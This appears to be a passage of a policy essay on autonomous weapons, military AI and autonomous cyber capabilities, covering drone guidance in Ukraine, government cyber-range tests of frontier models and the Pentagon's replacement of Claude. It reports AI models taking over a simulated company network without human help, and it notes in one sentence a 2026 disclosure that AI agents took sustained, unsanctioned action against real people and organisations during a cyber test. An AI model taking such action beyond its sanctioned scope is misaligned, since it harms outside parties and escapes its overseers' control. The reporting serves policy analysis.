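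An armed force's use of a classified cloud service depends on government decisions at every stage, whereas a drone maker can buy a small computer from a reseller without anyone's permission. Officials must sign a contract, approve the system for secret data and pay for continued access. The supplier also keeps some control because it updates the AI model and sets terms of use. A disagreement over such terms led the Pentagon to remove Claude.

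### People, start-ups and investors

People carry their skills into weapons work when they change employers or found companies. Universities often limit military work. According to Boulanin, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, let its researchers take military money only for basic and applied research, and such limits are one reason why academics set up businesses alongside their university work. Marc Raibert founded the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 1992 out of a research group at the institute, and the company later won several Pentagon development contracts.

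Venture capital speeds up this transfer. Its investors fund young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to grow enormously. Boulanin observes that traditional arms makers seldom develop a weapon without assurance that their government will buy it. A start-up with private money can build the weapon first and look for a buyer afterwards. In June 2025, investors put $2.5 billion into Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons whose founder had earlier created the Oculus virtual-reality headset. Their returns still depend on government orders, since states are almost the only lawful customers for such weapons.

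Ukraine has brought many of these companies to the front. РБК-Україна's *Україна розширює застосування ШІ на фронті* ("Ukraine expands the use of AI at the front") reports that more than 200 firms there make drones that use AI. Some of the technology comes from abroad. Swift Beat, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, supplies Bumblebee drones that can pick out a particular target, lock onto it and finish the attack under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026). That title introduces an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a start-up that has an obvious interest in the claim because it makes drone guidance.

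### Autonomy by small steps

In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the lawyers Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) use this pattern to argue against a ban. They expect military demand and civilian supply to bring about autonomy "one small automated step at a time".

Armed forces want automation because the faster system wins an engagement, other things being equal. Governments also face pressure to protect their own soldiers and foreign civilians. In Libya in 2011, crewed NATO aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit mobile vehicles in towns full of civilians, and commanders asked the United States for surveillance drones and later for armed ones. Private industry, meanwhile, develops robotics and AI for its own purposes, regardless of military demand. Anderson and colleagues predict that people who come to trust driverless cars will expect armed forces to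 use similar technology, and may even see its use as a moral duty.

A series of modest changes lies between these pressures, like those Anderson and Waxman had imagined two years earlier for a peacekeepers' robot. The 2014 article adds a stage at which the weapon needs permission only when its estimate of civilian harm exceeds a set level. Designers may also automate the rest of a vehicle first and then find that they have to automate the weapon for it to keep pace. Anderson and colleagues call the tipping point between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one "very thin and, in practice, unstable". None of these changes gives a ban an obvious place to draw the line. Anderson and colleagues also think that a ban would sacrifice the chance of more precise attacks, and they would rather regulate development, deployment and use under existing law.

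Events in Ukraine support much of this. Guidance for the last few hundred metres came first, and software that chooses targets followed. Molfar and AIN say that Russian systems would now be fully autonomous if the operator who confirms the target were removed, and that removing the operator is no longer a technical problem. Ukraine's position is also unclear. Its defence ministry says that a person makes the final decision about each target, while Meduza reports that, according to Fedorov, Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

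The difference between following a target and choosing one is small, but laws often set limits on a continuous scale, as speed limits do. Reporters, officials and analysts all treated the July strike as new because a machine appeared to have chosen the target, and the draft text in Geneva draws its boundary at much the same place. The software also differs by more than degree. A program that follows an object marked by a pilot does not need to know what the object is. A program that chooses targets has to recognise them, so someone must decide which classes of object it should attack and supply the pictures to train it. If the Ukrainian analysis of the Zaporizhzhia drone is right, someone chose propane tanks as a class to attack.

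### Why transfer is harder than it looks

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, questioned the assumption that civilian technology passes easily into weapons. She noted that supporters of a ban use this assumption to argue that a ban is urgent, while opponents use it to argue that a ban is impractical. Both could be right, since weapons may arrive quickly and also be difficult to stop. If transfer is slow, however, the case for urgency weakens and a ban becomes more practical.

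Drawing on general research about technology transfer, Verbruggen expected civilian technology to pass into military use slowly. Civilian and defence companies do business differently, have few social ties and have working cultures that fit together poorly. Many civilian engineers resist working with the military. Armed forces also have to adapt civilian products to their own standards and develop purely military applications themselves. This forecast was based on theory, so it can be checked against later events.

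Business practices have changed most where a war forced them to. Ukrainian units can spend their points on equipment in the online marketplace, and Military Times reports that front-line units collect the Vector reconnaissance drone directly from its German maker's factories in Ukraine. Six makers received purchase recommendations after the guidance test. Evidence from a country fighting for survival may not apply to peacetime ministries, whose annual budgets and long contracts still determine how quickly they buy equipment.

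Ties between soldiers and developers have also grown. According to РБК-Україна, more than 100 Ukrainian companies can train their software on real combat data in a protected environment that the state provides.

Engineers have become less reluctant to work on weapons, though some reluctance remains. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. In Ukraine and Russia, the war has given many engineers a reason to work on weapons despite such doubts, or a job doing so.

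Military standards still hinder the use of civilian technology in weapons, but less than they did. Plaksin insists that a maker cannot add guidance to just any drone, because the camera, video link and aircraft must be designed around it. PG Robotics sells drones designed this way and so has a commercial interest in the claim, and Plaksin concedes that simpler add-on products exist. Cheap drones have also lowered the standard that components must meet. A missile that must work after twenty years in storage needs expensive parts, whereas a drone that flies once can use a hobbyist's computer. Molfar and AIN argue that even a 25 per cent error rate in the software hardly matters to an attacker with enough drones. Such errors can endanger people near the target, who have no say in the purchase.

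The need for purely military applications has weakened least. Civilian image collections contain few aerial images of camouflaged tanks obscured by smoke. The Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, an amount only a country at war could have gathered. Governments therefore control combat data, and a ministry that shares it can decide which companies receive it and for which targets.

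### Who paid for the civilian technology

Some civilian technology also began as military research. Boulanin lists GPS and the internet among the innovations that came out of projects at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that pays universities and companies to do the work. Driverless cars have a similar past. After Congress set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, DARPA held contests for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. No vehicle finished the first contest, but a Stanford team won the second, and its leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's driverless-car project. The technology is now returning to armed forces.

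This objection weakens the idea that autonomy developed beyond governments' control. States paid for much of the early research and could have attached conditions to the money, but that does not mean they can control the results today. The United States paid for the work behind the internet, but that gives it no power over the resellers who supply Nvidia modules to Russia. Commercial spending has also overtaken public spending in much of the field. The Pentagon's declared budget for research on autonomy was $149 million in 2015, far less than the research budgets of the big technology companies.

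For physical weapons, the first premise is largely right about components and general methods but wrong about much of the rest. Companies developed the chips, cameras and image recognition for civilian buyers, often building on earlier work that states had paid for. Warheads, combat data and the task of making everything function under attack remain military. Some autonomous weapons owe little to civilian industry. Arms companies built the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun and Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks out its own targets, with recognition software that predates the current AI boom.

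The second premise is mostly wrong, because armed forces do not acquire autonomous drones by accident. Ukraine's procurement agency awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, as Hodunova reports, and the defence ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision eventually. Molfar and AIN found that as early as 2023 a Russian drone manufacturer was telling the country's defence ministry about talks on a guidance system for FPV drones. Parts do cross borders against the wishes of their makers and governments, and Boulanin warned in 2016 that terrorist groups might arm commercial robots without any ministry's involvement. The premise is also partly right about armed forces, since officials can approve a guidance module, a batch of drones or access to a dataset without ever deciding how much of the choice of target to hand over to machines.

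## Why automation has gone further in cyber operations

Every armed drone needs a warhead and combat data, which the military controls. Software that attacks a computer network needs neither, and most of what it does need is already in commercial use. An autonomous cyber capability is software that, once launched, pursues a set goal in a network without further instructions, whether that goal is to break in or to keep intruders out. Jensen (2020) uses a similar definition in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, requiring only an encoded goal and the ability to act on the surroundings in pursuit of it. The category is wider than autonomous weapons because much of this software harms nobody.

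Programmers write a cyber tool's instructions before the operation begins, which pushes such tools towards autonomy from the start. The best-known early case is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program discovered in 2010 after it had entered the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to reach the plant's computers, but then manipulated data there without instructions from its makers. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, call it arguably the first highly autonomous weapon. That claim depends on whether software counts as a weapon, and it leaves out the close-in guns that navies had already used for decades.

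### Shared networks, shared tools and too many attacks

Armed forces send much of their traffic through the same cables, data centres and commercial software as everyone else. An attack on a military network may therefore pass through civilian machines, and a self-copying program may infect machines the attacker did not mean to hit.

Cyber attackers and defenders also share tools. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. These testers have the owner's permission, but they work much as a hostile intruder would, often with the same programs. An inspector who examined the software could not tell which use its holder intended, whereas a drone with a warhead is plainly a weapon.

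Defenders also have a strong reason to automate. In December 2026 Alex Hornberger, of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, said officials had long tried to "people our way out of problems" by hiring more staff to read security records, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. He said this could not keep up, and he wants software to handle routine work. In Britain, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

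### What a civilian model can already do

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 per cent, it would still succeed 12 times in a row about once in twenty tries, so the results suggest a high success rate under these conditions but don't establish an exact figure.

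Progress had been quick. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier simulation, of a small, weakly defended network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the December test made things easier for the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real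 ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have left a human team time to notice and intervene. Individual steps may take seconds, but the common claim that cyberattacks are too fast for people does not fully hold for attacks of this kind. The median run cost $168, so an attacker with $168,000 could pay for about a thousand at once. The number of simultaneous attacks may therefore be a bigger problem for defenders than their speed.

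OpenAI is a civilian company and GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, so this capability existed before any defence ministry ordered it. It may have emerged without anyone deciding to develop attack skills. After testing an earlier OpenAI model, AISI concluded that such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a rule against training models to attack would leave much of the problem unaddressed. The premise that weapons technology has civilian origins is therefore stronger for cyber operations than for drones.

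States still have some influence because someone controls access to the model. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards. A legislature could set such a threshold itself and make the safeguards compulsory.

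Controlling access would work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute expects that open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. Governments may therefore be able to rely on controlling access for about a year.

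### Why states hurried over robots

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who had argued against banning autonomous weapons, asked in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (2016) why diplomats had not sought to regulate cyber weapons first. States had already used cyber weapons, while he regarded fully autonomous weapons as still hypothetical. He also thought cyber weapons were more dangerous, because they can copy themselves and damage civilian systems far from any battlefield, and because small teams can build them. Yet nobody had started a campaign to "Ban Killer Apps". Anderson did not think this was because a cyber ban would be unenforceable, since he believed a ban on autonomous weapons would be unenforceable too.

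Parts of this comparison are out of date. Anderson expected autonomous weapons to stay complex, expensive and dependent on a strong arms industry, but Ukraine and Russia now put guidance software on cheap drones. His ranking of the dangers also looks doubtful, since no known cyber operation has killed nearly as many people as the drone war in Ukraine. Human pilots steered most of those drones, but the war shows how destructive cheap machines can be in large numbers.

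Anderson offered several hypotheses. One was self-interest. Many states could build cyber weapons and wanted to keep them, while only a handful could build autonomous weapons, so the others gained by restraining those few. If that were the main reason, support for limits should have faded as cheap drones spread, but in December 2024 the UN General Assembly still voted by 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia was one of the three against, yet it wants binding rules for cyberspace, where it has ample means of attack. Its other aims help explain this. At the UN in July 2026, its delegate named the undermining of sovereignty and interference in internal affairs as the greatest danger, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, so the treaty Russia wants would probably cover much more than weapons.

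Another answer was domestic politics. Anderson suspected that some Western European governments, safe under American protection, adopted whatever cause campaigners had chosen, and that Human Rights Watch happened to choose robots. Campaigners did shape the agenda, and no comparable movement against cyber weapons has appeared since. But this explains little outside Europe. Latin American and Caribbean governments jointly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in 2023. It also fits Europe less well since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which has left few governments there indifferent to their own defence.

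Anderson also argued that governments become more realistic about weapons once they exist. Officials who have to deal with existing cyber tools can see how little a treaty could enforce and how much they might lose by signing one, whereas it is easier to propose sweeping principles for imaginary robots. Autonomous weapons have since become real, and the Geneva talks have indeed become more detailed and remain inconclusive. Experience has not ended the demand for a treaty, though, and in cyberspace it has recently increased the demand for some kind of agreement. After an AI-enabled attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent international action to keep AI under human control. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, told a conference in Doha that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according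 to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Neither proposed that states give up their own cyber weapons, which fits Anderson's view that governments are slow to restrict tools they already use.

His last answer has held up best. Governments struggle to tell crime from spying or preparation for war, and often cannot quickly establish who is behind an intrusion. A treaty would have to define these categories in advance. Anderson barely mentions another difficulty. The access that lets intelligence agencies read a rival's files may also let them destroy those files, so a state that gave up its means of attack would risk losing a source of intelligence.

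Chance may also have played a part. Liivoja and Väljataga report that the drafters of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons set cyber tools aside because time was short and the subject was already complicated. The Geneva experts also avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. Different delegations then developed expertise in each subject, which now makes the two discussions harder to combine. This looks like a small case of path dependence in diplomacy, although the evidence does not show that a joint negotiation would have gone better.

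### A counterattack through a hospital

Suppose that, during a war, enemy hackers take over a server in a civilian hospital and use it to attack an army's supply network. The army's defence software traces the traffic to the server and deletes its files within seconds. The attack stops, but doctors lose access to their patients' records and a patient dies after receiving the wrong drug.

Under the duty of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, planners must do everything feasible to check that a target is neither civilian nor specially protected, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target proves unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether deleting data is an "attack", but under most views an operation that can be expected to injure patients would be one. Even if it were not, the article requires constant care to spare civilians in all military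 operations.

Probably nobody could have checked who owned the server in the few seconds available, but the software could have blocked the hospital's traffic at the edge of the army's own network just as quickly, without affecting any patient records. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to automate blocking, but a poor reason to automate counterattacks. Hospitals also have special protection, which they can lose only if they are used for acts harmful to the enemy, and then generally only after ignoring a warning, which software that strikes within seconds does not give.

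The case is harder if blocking fails and the supply network is about to collapse. Soldiers may die without ammunition or medical supplies, and by then the army may be able to stop the attack only through the server. It would still have to weigh the harm to patients and look for a narrower measure, such as cutting the hackers' connection while leaving the hospital's files intact, which someone would need to have prepared beforehand.

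Jensen argues that the rules on precaution require an analysis but don't require a human to perform it, and that software could one day do it as well as a person or better. The ICRC wants people to keep making these judgements. Under both views, the counterattack in the hospital's case was wrong, because neither a person nor the software considered who depended on the server. The two views would differ only if the software had made a sound assessment and struck without anyone's approval.

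By the time of the counterattack, nobody had a real chance to intervene, but many people had made earlier choices that allowed it. The ministry could have bought a system that acted only inside its own network. Its engineers could have made counterattacks depend on a person's approval, and the lawyers who reviewed the system could have refused to clear it without that restriction. The commander could have left the counterattack function off. The hackers bear much of the blame for hiding behind a hospital, but that does not release the army from its duties.

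Written limits may not be enough, either. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. A ministry that wants its software to stay inside a network therefore has to block the routes out of it as well as instruct the software to stay. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to be careful. Chris Cardran of the security software company Splunk told the same audience as Hornberger that a person must stay involved, because an automated response "could actually cause some damage".

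### The limits states have tried

States began discussing the security of computer networks at the UN in the late 1990s. In 2015 a group of government experts proposed 11 voluntary norms, which the UN later confirmed. CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* calls them the most relevant framework for cybersecurity in international law. Under these norms, states should not damage infrastructure that serves the public or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. In the case of the hijacked hospital, the victim could use the latter norm to ask the hospital's government to shut down the server before resorting to force.

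The norms have given governments a common vocabulary and a standard for criticising one another, but their effect on conduct is harder to see. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that state behaviour has not meaningfully changed, citing the huge online fraud compounds that operate openly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The article treats the duty to stop such activity as binding law, but some governments accept it only as a voluntary norm. The evidence that the norms have failed is one-sided because nobody can count the attacks they may have prevented, but there is even less evidence that they have succeeded.

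Since 2026, states have held this discussion in the UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that replaced a series of temporary groups. At its first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, delegates discussed threats, norms, international law and a directory of contact points for use between governments, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia and several other states want new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, want them to stay voluntary. Russia also asked the forum to discuss the "militarisation of the private sector", meaning that large technology companies present themselves as neutral while working for armed forces and intelligence services. Whatever Russia's motives, the description fits several of the companies with Pentagon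 contracts.

Many of the people who defend networks were absent from the UN forum on cyber rules. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Russia alone objected to 43, and a single objection is enough to exclude an applicant. Kommersant reports that European states also rejected some Russian applicants. The forum has secured regular meetings but has not yet produced a new limit on anyone's cyber operations.

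Export controls are more concrete. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to require export licences for systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The United States did not put the controls into force until 2022. The controls let governments stop sales, and in 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold surveillance software to governments. But each member decides on its own licences, and China is not a member. The controls also cover products designed for intrusion, not general-purpose AI models, and they generally exempt software published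 for anyone to download.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the commercial market for hacking tools, including spyware. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice, which more than twenty states supported. Under the code, governments should supervise their own use of such tools, vet the companies they buy from and control exports. Its main achievement is treating governments as customers whose purchases shape the market, but it has no means of enforcement. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, did not join the founding declaration. The code also depends on governments buying hacking tools from specialist suppliers, so it will have less effect if they can do the same work with a general-purpose AI model.

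## Lock-in inside armed forces

An armed force that uses a general-purpose AI model can come to depend on the model's supplier, on the use of such models in general, or on the organisation that has developed around them.

Lock-in to a supplier means a force cannot easily get the same capability from anyone else. To switch, it needs a new contract, security approval for the replacement and new connections to its other software, and its staff work more slowly while they adjust. Lock-in to a technique means the force cannot easily do the job any other way, whoever sells the tools. Abandoning the technique would mean training people to do what the software did, or accepting slower operations. Lock-in to an organisation arises when headquarters, budgets and careers depend on a way of fighting. Changing it would mean closing offices and retraining people, against opposition from the officers, contractors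 and legislators who stand to lose.

The argument that states have already made most of their choices about automation holds only if they are locked in to the technique. A government that cannot stop using software to find targets has little left to decide about automation, even if it can switch suppliers. If it is only locked in to one supplier, it can still limit what it does with the product.

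### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, the data company behind Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership in November 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The BBC reports that analysts used Maven to call up satellite images and drone footage, then had language models such as Claude identify possible targets. Valinsky (2026) notes in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that Claude was the only AI model available on the classified network until the spring of 2026.

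Anthropic accepted military use of Claude except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes.

In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered its removal anyway and gave the Pentagon six months to complete it. Hegseth also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their defence work. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace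 the model while using it in a war.

CBS News reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, could exempt critical work only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

In March, Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven to replace Claude, because the system contained automated workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Some officials went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers stood to lose the software agents they had made. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Contractors also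 had to find Claude before they could remove it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that users may not know a program relies on Anthropic, because software firms build on one another's products.

The deadline moved twice, from 27 August, six months after the order, to 29 September. Davies set a 180-day limit in a memo of 6 March, then restarted the count on 2 April. The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Some of the delay was deliberate. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. A San Francisco judge struck down one of Hegseth's two supply chain designations on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 to 1 on 25 September, according to MeriTalk.

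Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

That was 39 days later than first planned, but much sooner than Saunders's shortest estimate. The time taken is only a rough guide to the technical difficulty, because paperwork and reluctance lengthened the process and earlier negotiations shortened it. By mid-February the Pentagon was already discussing classified work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. None of these accounts gives a total cost.

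### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael also said on 10 September that all work on Maven had switched to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said the Pentagon was still using Claude in the last week of September or the first days of October, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several described Claude as embedded in Maven.

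The two accounts may be partly compatible. The BBC's sources might have seen Claude in the tenth of the work that had not yet moved, or in units that moved late. Practice differed between units. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as March that the corps would not use Claude within Maven. A complete switch before June is unlikely, because Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the Pentagon was still testing replacements for its classified systems. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as quick and easy, and some of the contractors may have had an interest in making it look slow and difficult.

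The end date is uncertain too. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that when a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered that it was not using Claude for "war activities" or "supply chain activities". That answer is narrower than the October statement. The scope of "removal" is also unclear. According to Mondaq, government lawyers had told a court that one of the two designations did not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for Pentagon systems, so code that Claude wrote may remain in service. The figure of 220 days is therefore better read as a minimum for a full withdrawal.

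### The supplier changed and the technique stayed

Nobody in the dispute proposed doing without language models. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks used for mission planning and weapons targeting, according to TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*. It has also signed a contract with xAI. Michael says that Maven users like the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find xAI's Grok far faster, but in March a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts are anecdotal. Project Maven had already survived the loss of a supplier, when Google withdrew in 2018 and Palantir stepped in.

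The Pentagon's dependence on Claude meets the three-part test for path dependence. Real alternatives existed at the start, because other companies sold the Pentagon comparable models for unclassified work, although Anthropic was the first to bring one onto classified networks. Returns grew with use as staff became comfortable with Claude and built workflows on it. Leaving cost more than an ordinary upgrade would have. Users stayed loyal partly because of Claude's quality, not only because of past investment.

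The dependence did not amount to lock-in, because Trump and Hegseth were willing to stop using Claude despite the burden, much of which fell on analysts, programmers and contractors. A procurement office with an ordinary complaint about price might well have kept it.

Palantir would be harder to replace than Anthropic was. In 2024 its platform drew on 179 sources of data in the Middle East command alone, according to CSIS, and NATO allies use it too. Palantir says its software works with any company's model, which makes it easier for a ministry to change models but not to leave Palantir. On 9 March, ten days after the order against Claude, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget.

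Automated targeting appears to bring large gains. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. A force that gave up the whole system might need a hundred times as many staff to keep that pace.

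These exercise figures may not hold in a war, and the number of targets struck does not measure how many were the right ones. Language models probably explain little of the difference in staff numbers, since Palantir and Anthropic only announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. Maven had already saved a great deal of labour by showing drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map and by using image recognition to mark objects. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time just assembling the data.

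A force could therefore give up part of the technique. An anonymous official at the American agency that analyses satellite imagery said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. If that is right, a force that gave up only language models would lose four-fifths of its speed but still work ten times faster than it did before adopting either. It would also keep the shared map, which involves no automated judgement about targets.

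The evidence for lock-in is weaker for the technique than for the supplier. Armed forces had alternatives at the start, including a shared map with more human analysts. Maven becomes more valuable with each new source of data, but its language models improve mainly through civilian research rather than military use. Nobody has tried to leave, so how difficult and expensive it would be is unknown. The evidence is at least as consistent with the Pentagon still preferring the tool as with it being unable to give it up.

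Language models could become harder to give up as older skills disappear. In 2026 some staff could fall back on Excel because they still knew how to do the work that way. If the next generation of analysts has only ever worked with a language model, the Pentagon would have to teach them the older methods before it could stop using the models.

### Gaining ability and losing control

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why governments keep getting into this position. A government that relies on private experts gains their abilities but loses control over what they develop, who else gets it and how it may be used. Stricter control reduces the benefit, because experts do their best work with some independence. A government that does the work itself loses much of their knowledge. No arrangement maximizes both expertise and control,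 so officials grow dissatisfied with each one and reform it.

Two pressures decide which way a reform goes. Rapid technological change pushes governments to leave companies free, because officials cannot keep up, while rivalry between great powers pushes governments to take control. Johansen and Kruck measure technological change partly by computing power and patents, and rivalry partly by military spending. American military spending was about thirteen times China's in the 1990s, seven times in 2010 and 3.7 times in 2015. Johansen and Kruck trace four periods in American policy on autonomous weapons.

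| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main approach | Source of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint research with companies and universities | Ambitious projects failed, including an early autonomous loitering weapon |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Fast | Moderate | Light rules and industry self-regulation | The Army struggled to oversee Boeing in a costly vehicle programme |
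| Mid to late 2010s | Slower | Strong | Research and new offices inside the Pentagon | Companies attracted the best staff |
| Early 2020s | Fast | Strong | Heavy use of companies under strict rules | Too early to judge when they wrote |

The theory is based on one country's history, and some of its dating is imprecise. For example, Johansen and Kruck place the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons in the period of in-house research, although by their own account light rules prevailed that year. Their main claim, that the arrangements keep changing, does not depend on exact dates.

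The dispute over Claude illustrates this trade-off. The Pentagon gained a capable model by letting one company become essential to its classified work, then found that the company would not supply it for every purpose. Michael also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026). When the Pentagon reasserted control, it gave up a tool that many of its staff considered the best available.

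It then bought from several competitors at once, which doesn't quite fit any of the four approaches. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one company might fall behind. Competition gives a government influence over each supplier while losing less capability, provided that several companies make good models and do not all refuse the same uses.

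A company's refusal limits a government only while the government cannot replace the company, so suppliers restrain governments less as switching gets easier. Companies can still insist on terms. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash inside and outside the company. But those limits depend on public pressure on one company, and another supplier may not face any.

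### A command built to last

The Pentagon is also creating a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). It would have "service-like authorities", meaning influence over staffing, money and procurement as well as operations. Each service will set up its own component command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army had ordered its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

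Hegseth wants the change to be hard to reverse. He said that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Under the 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the services were to receive directions on robotics career fields by 4 December, and the Pentagon is to consult Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command is due to reach initial operational capability, the point at which a new unit can start limited operations, by 1 October 2027.

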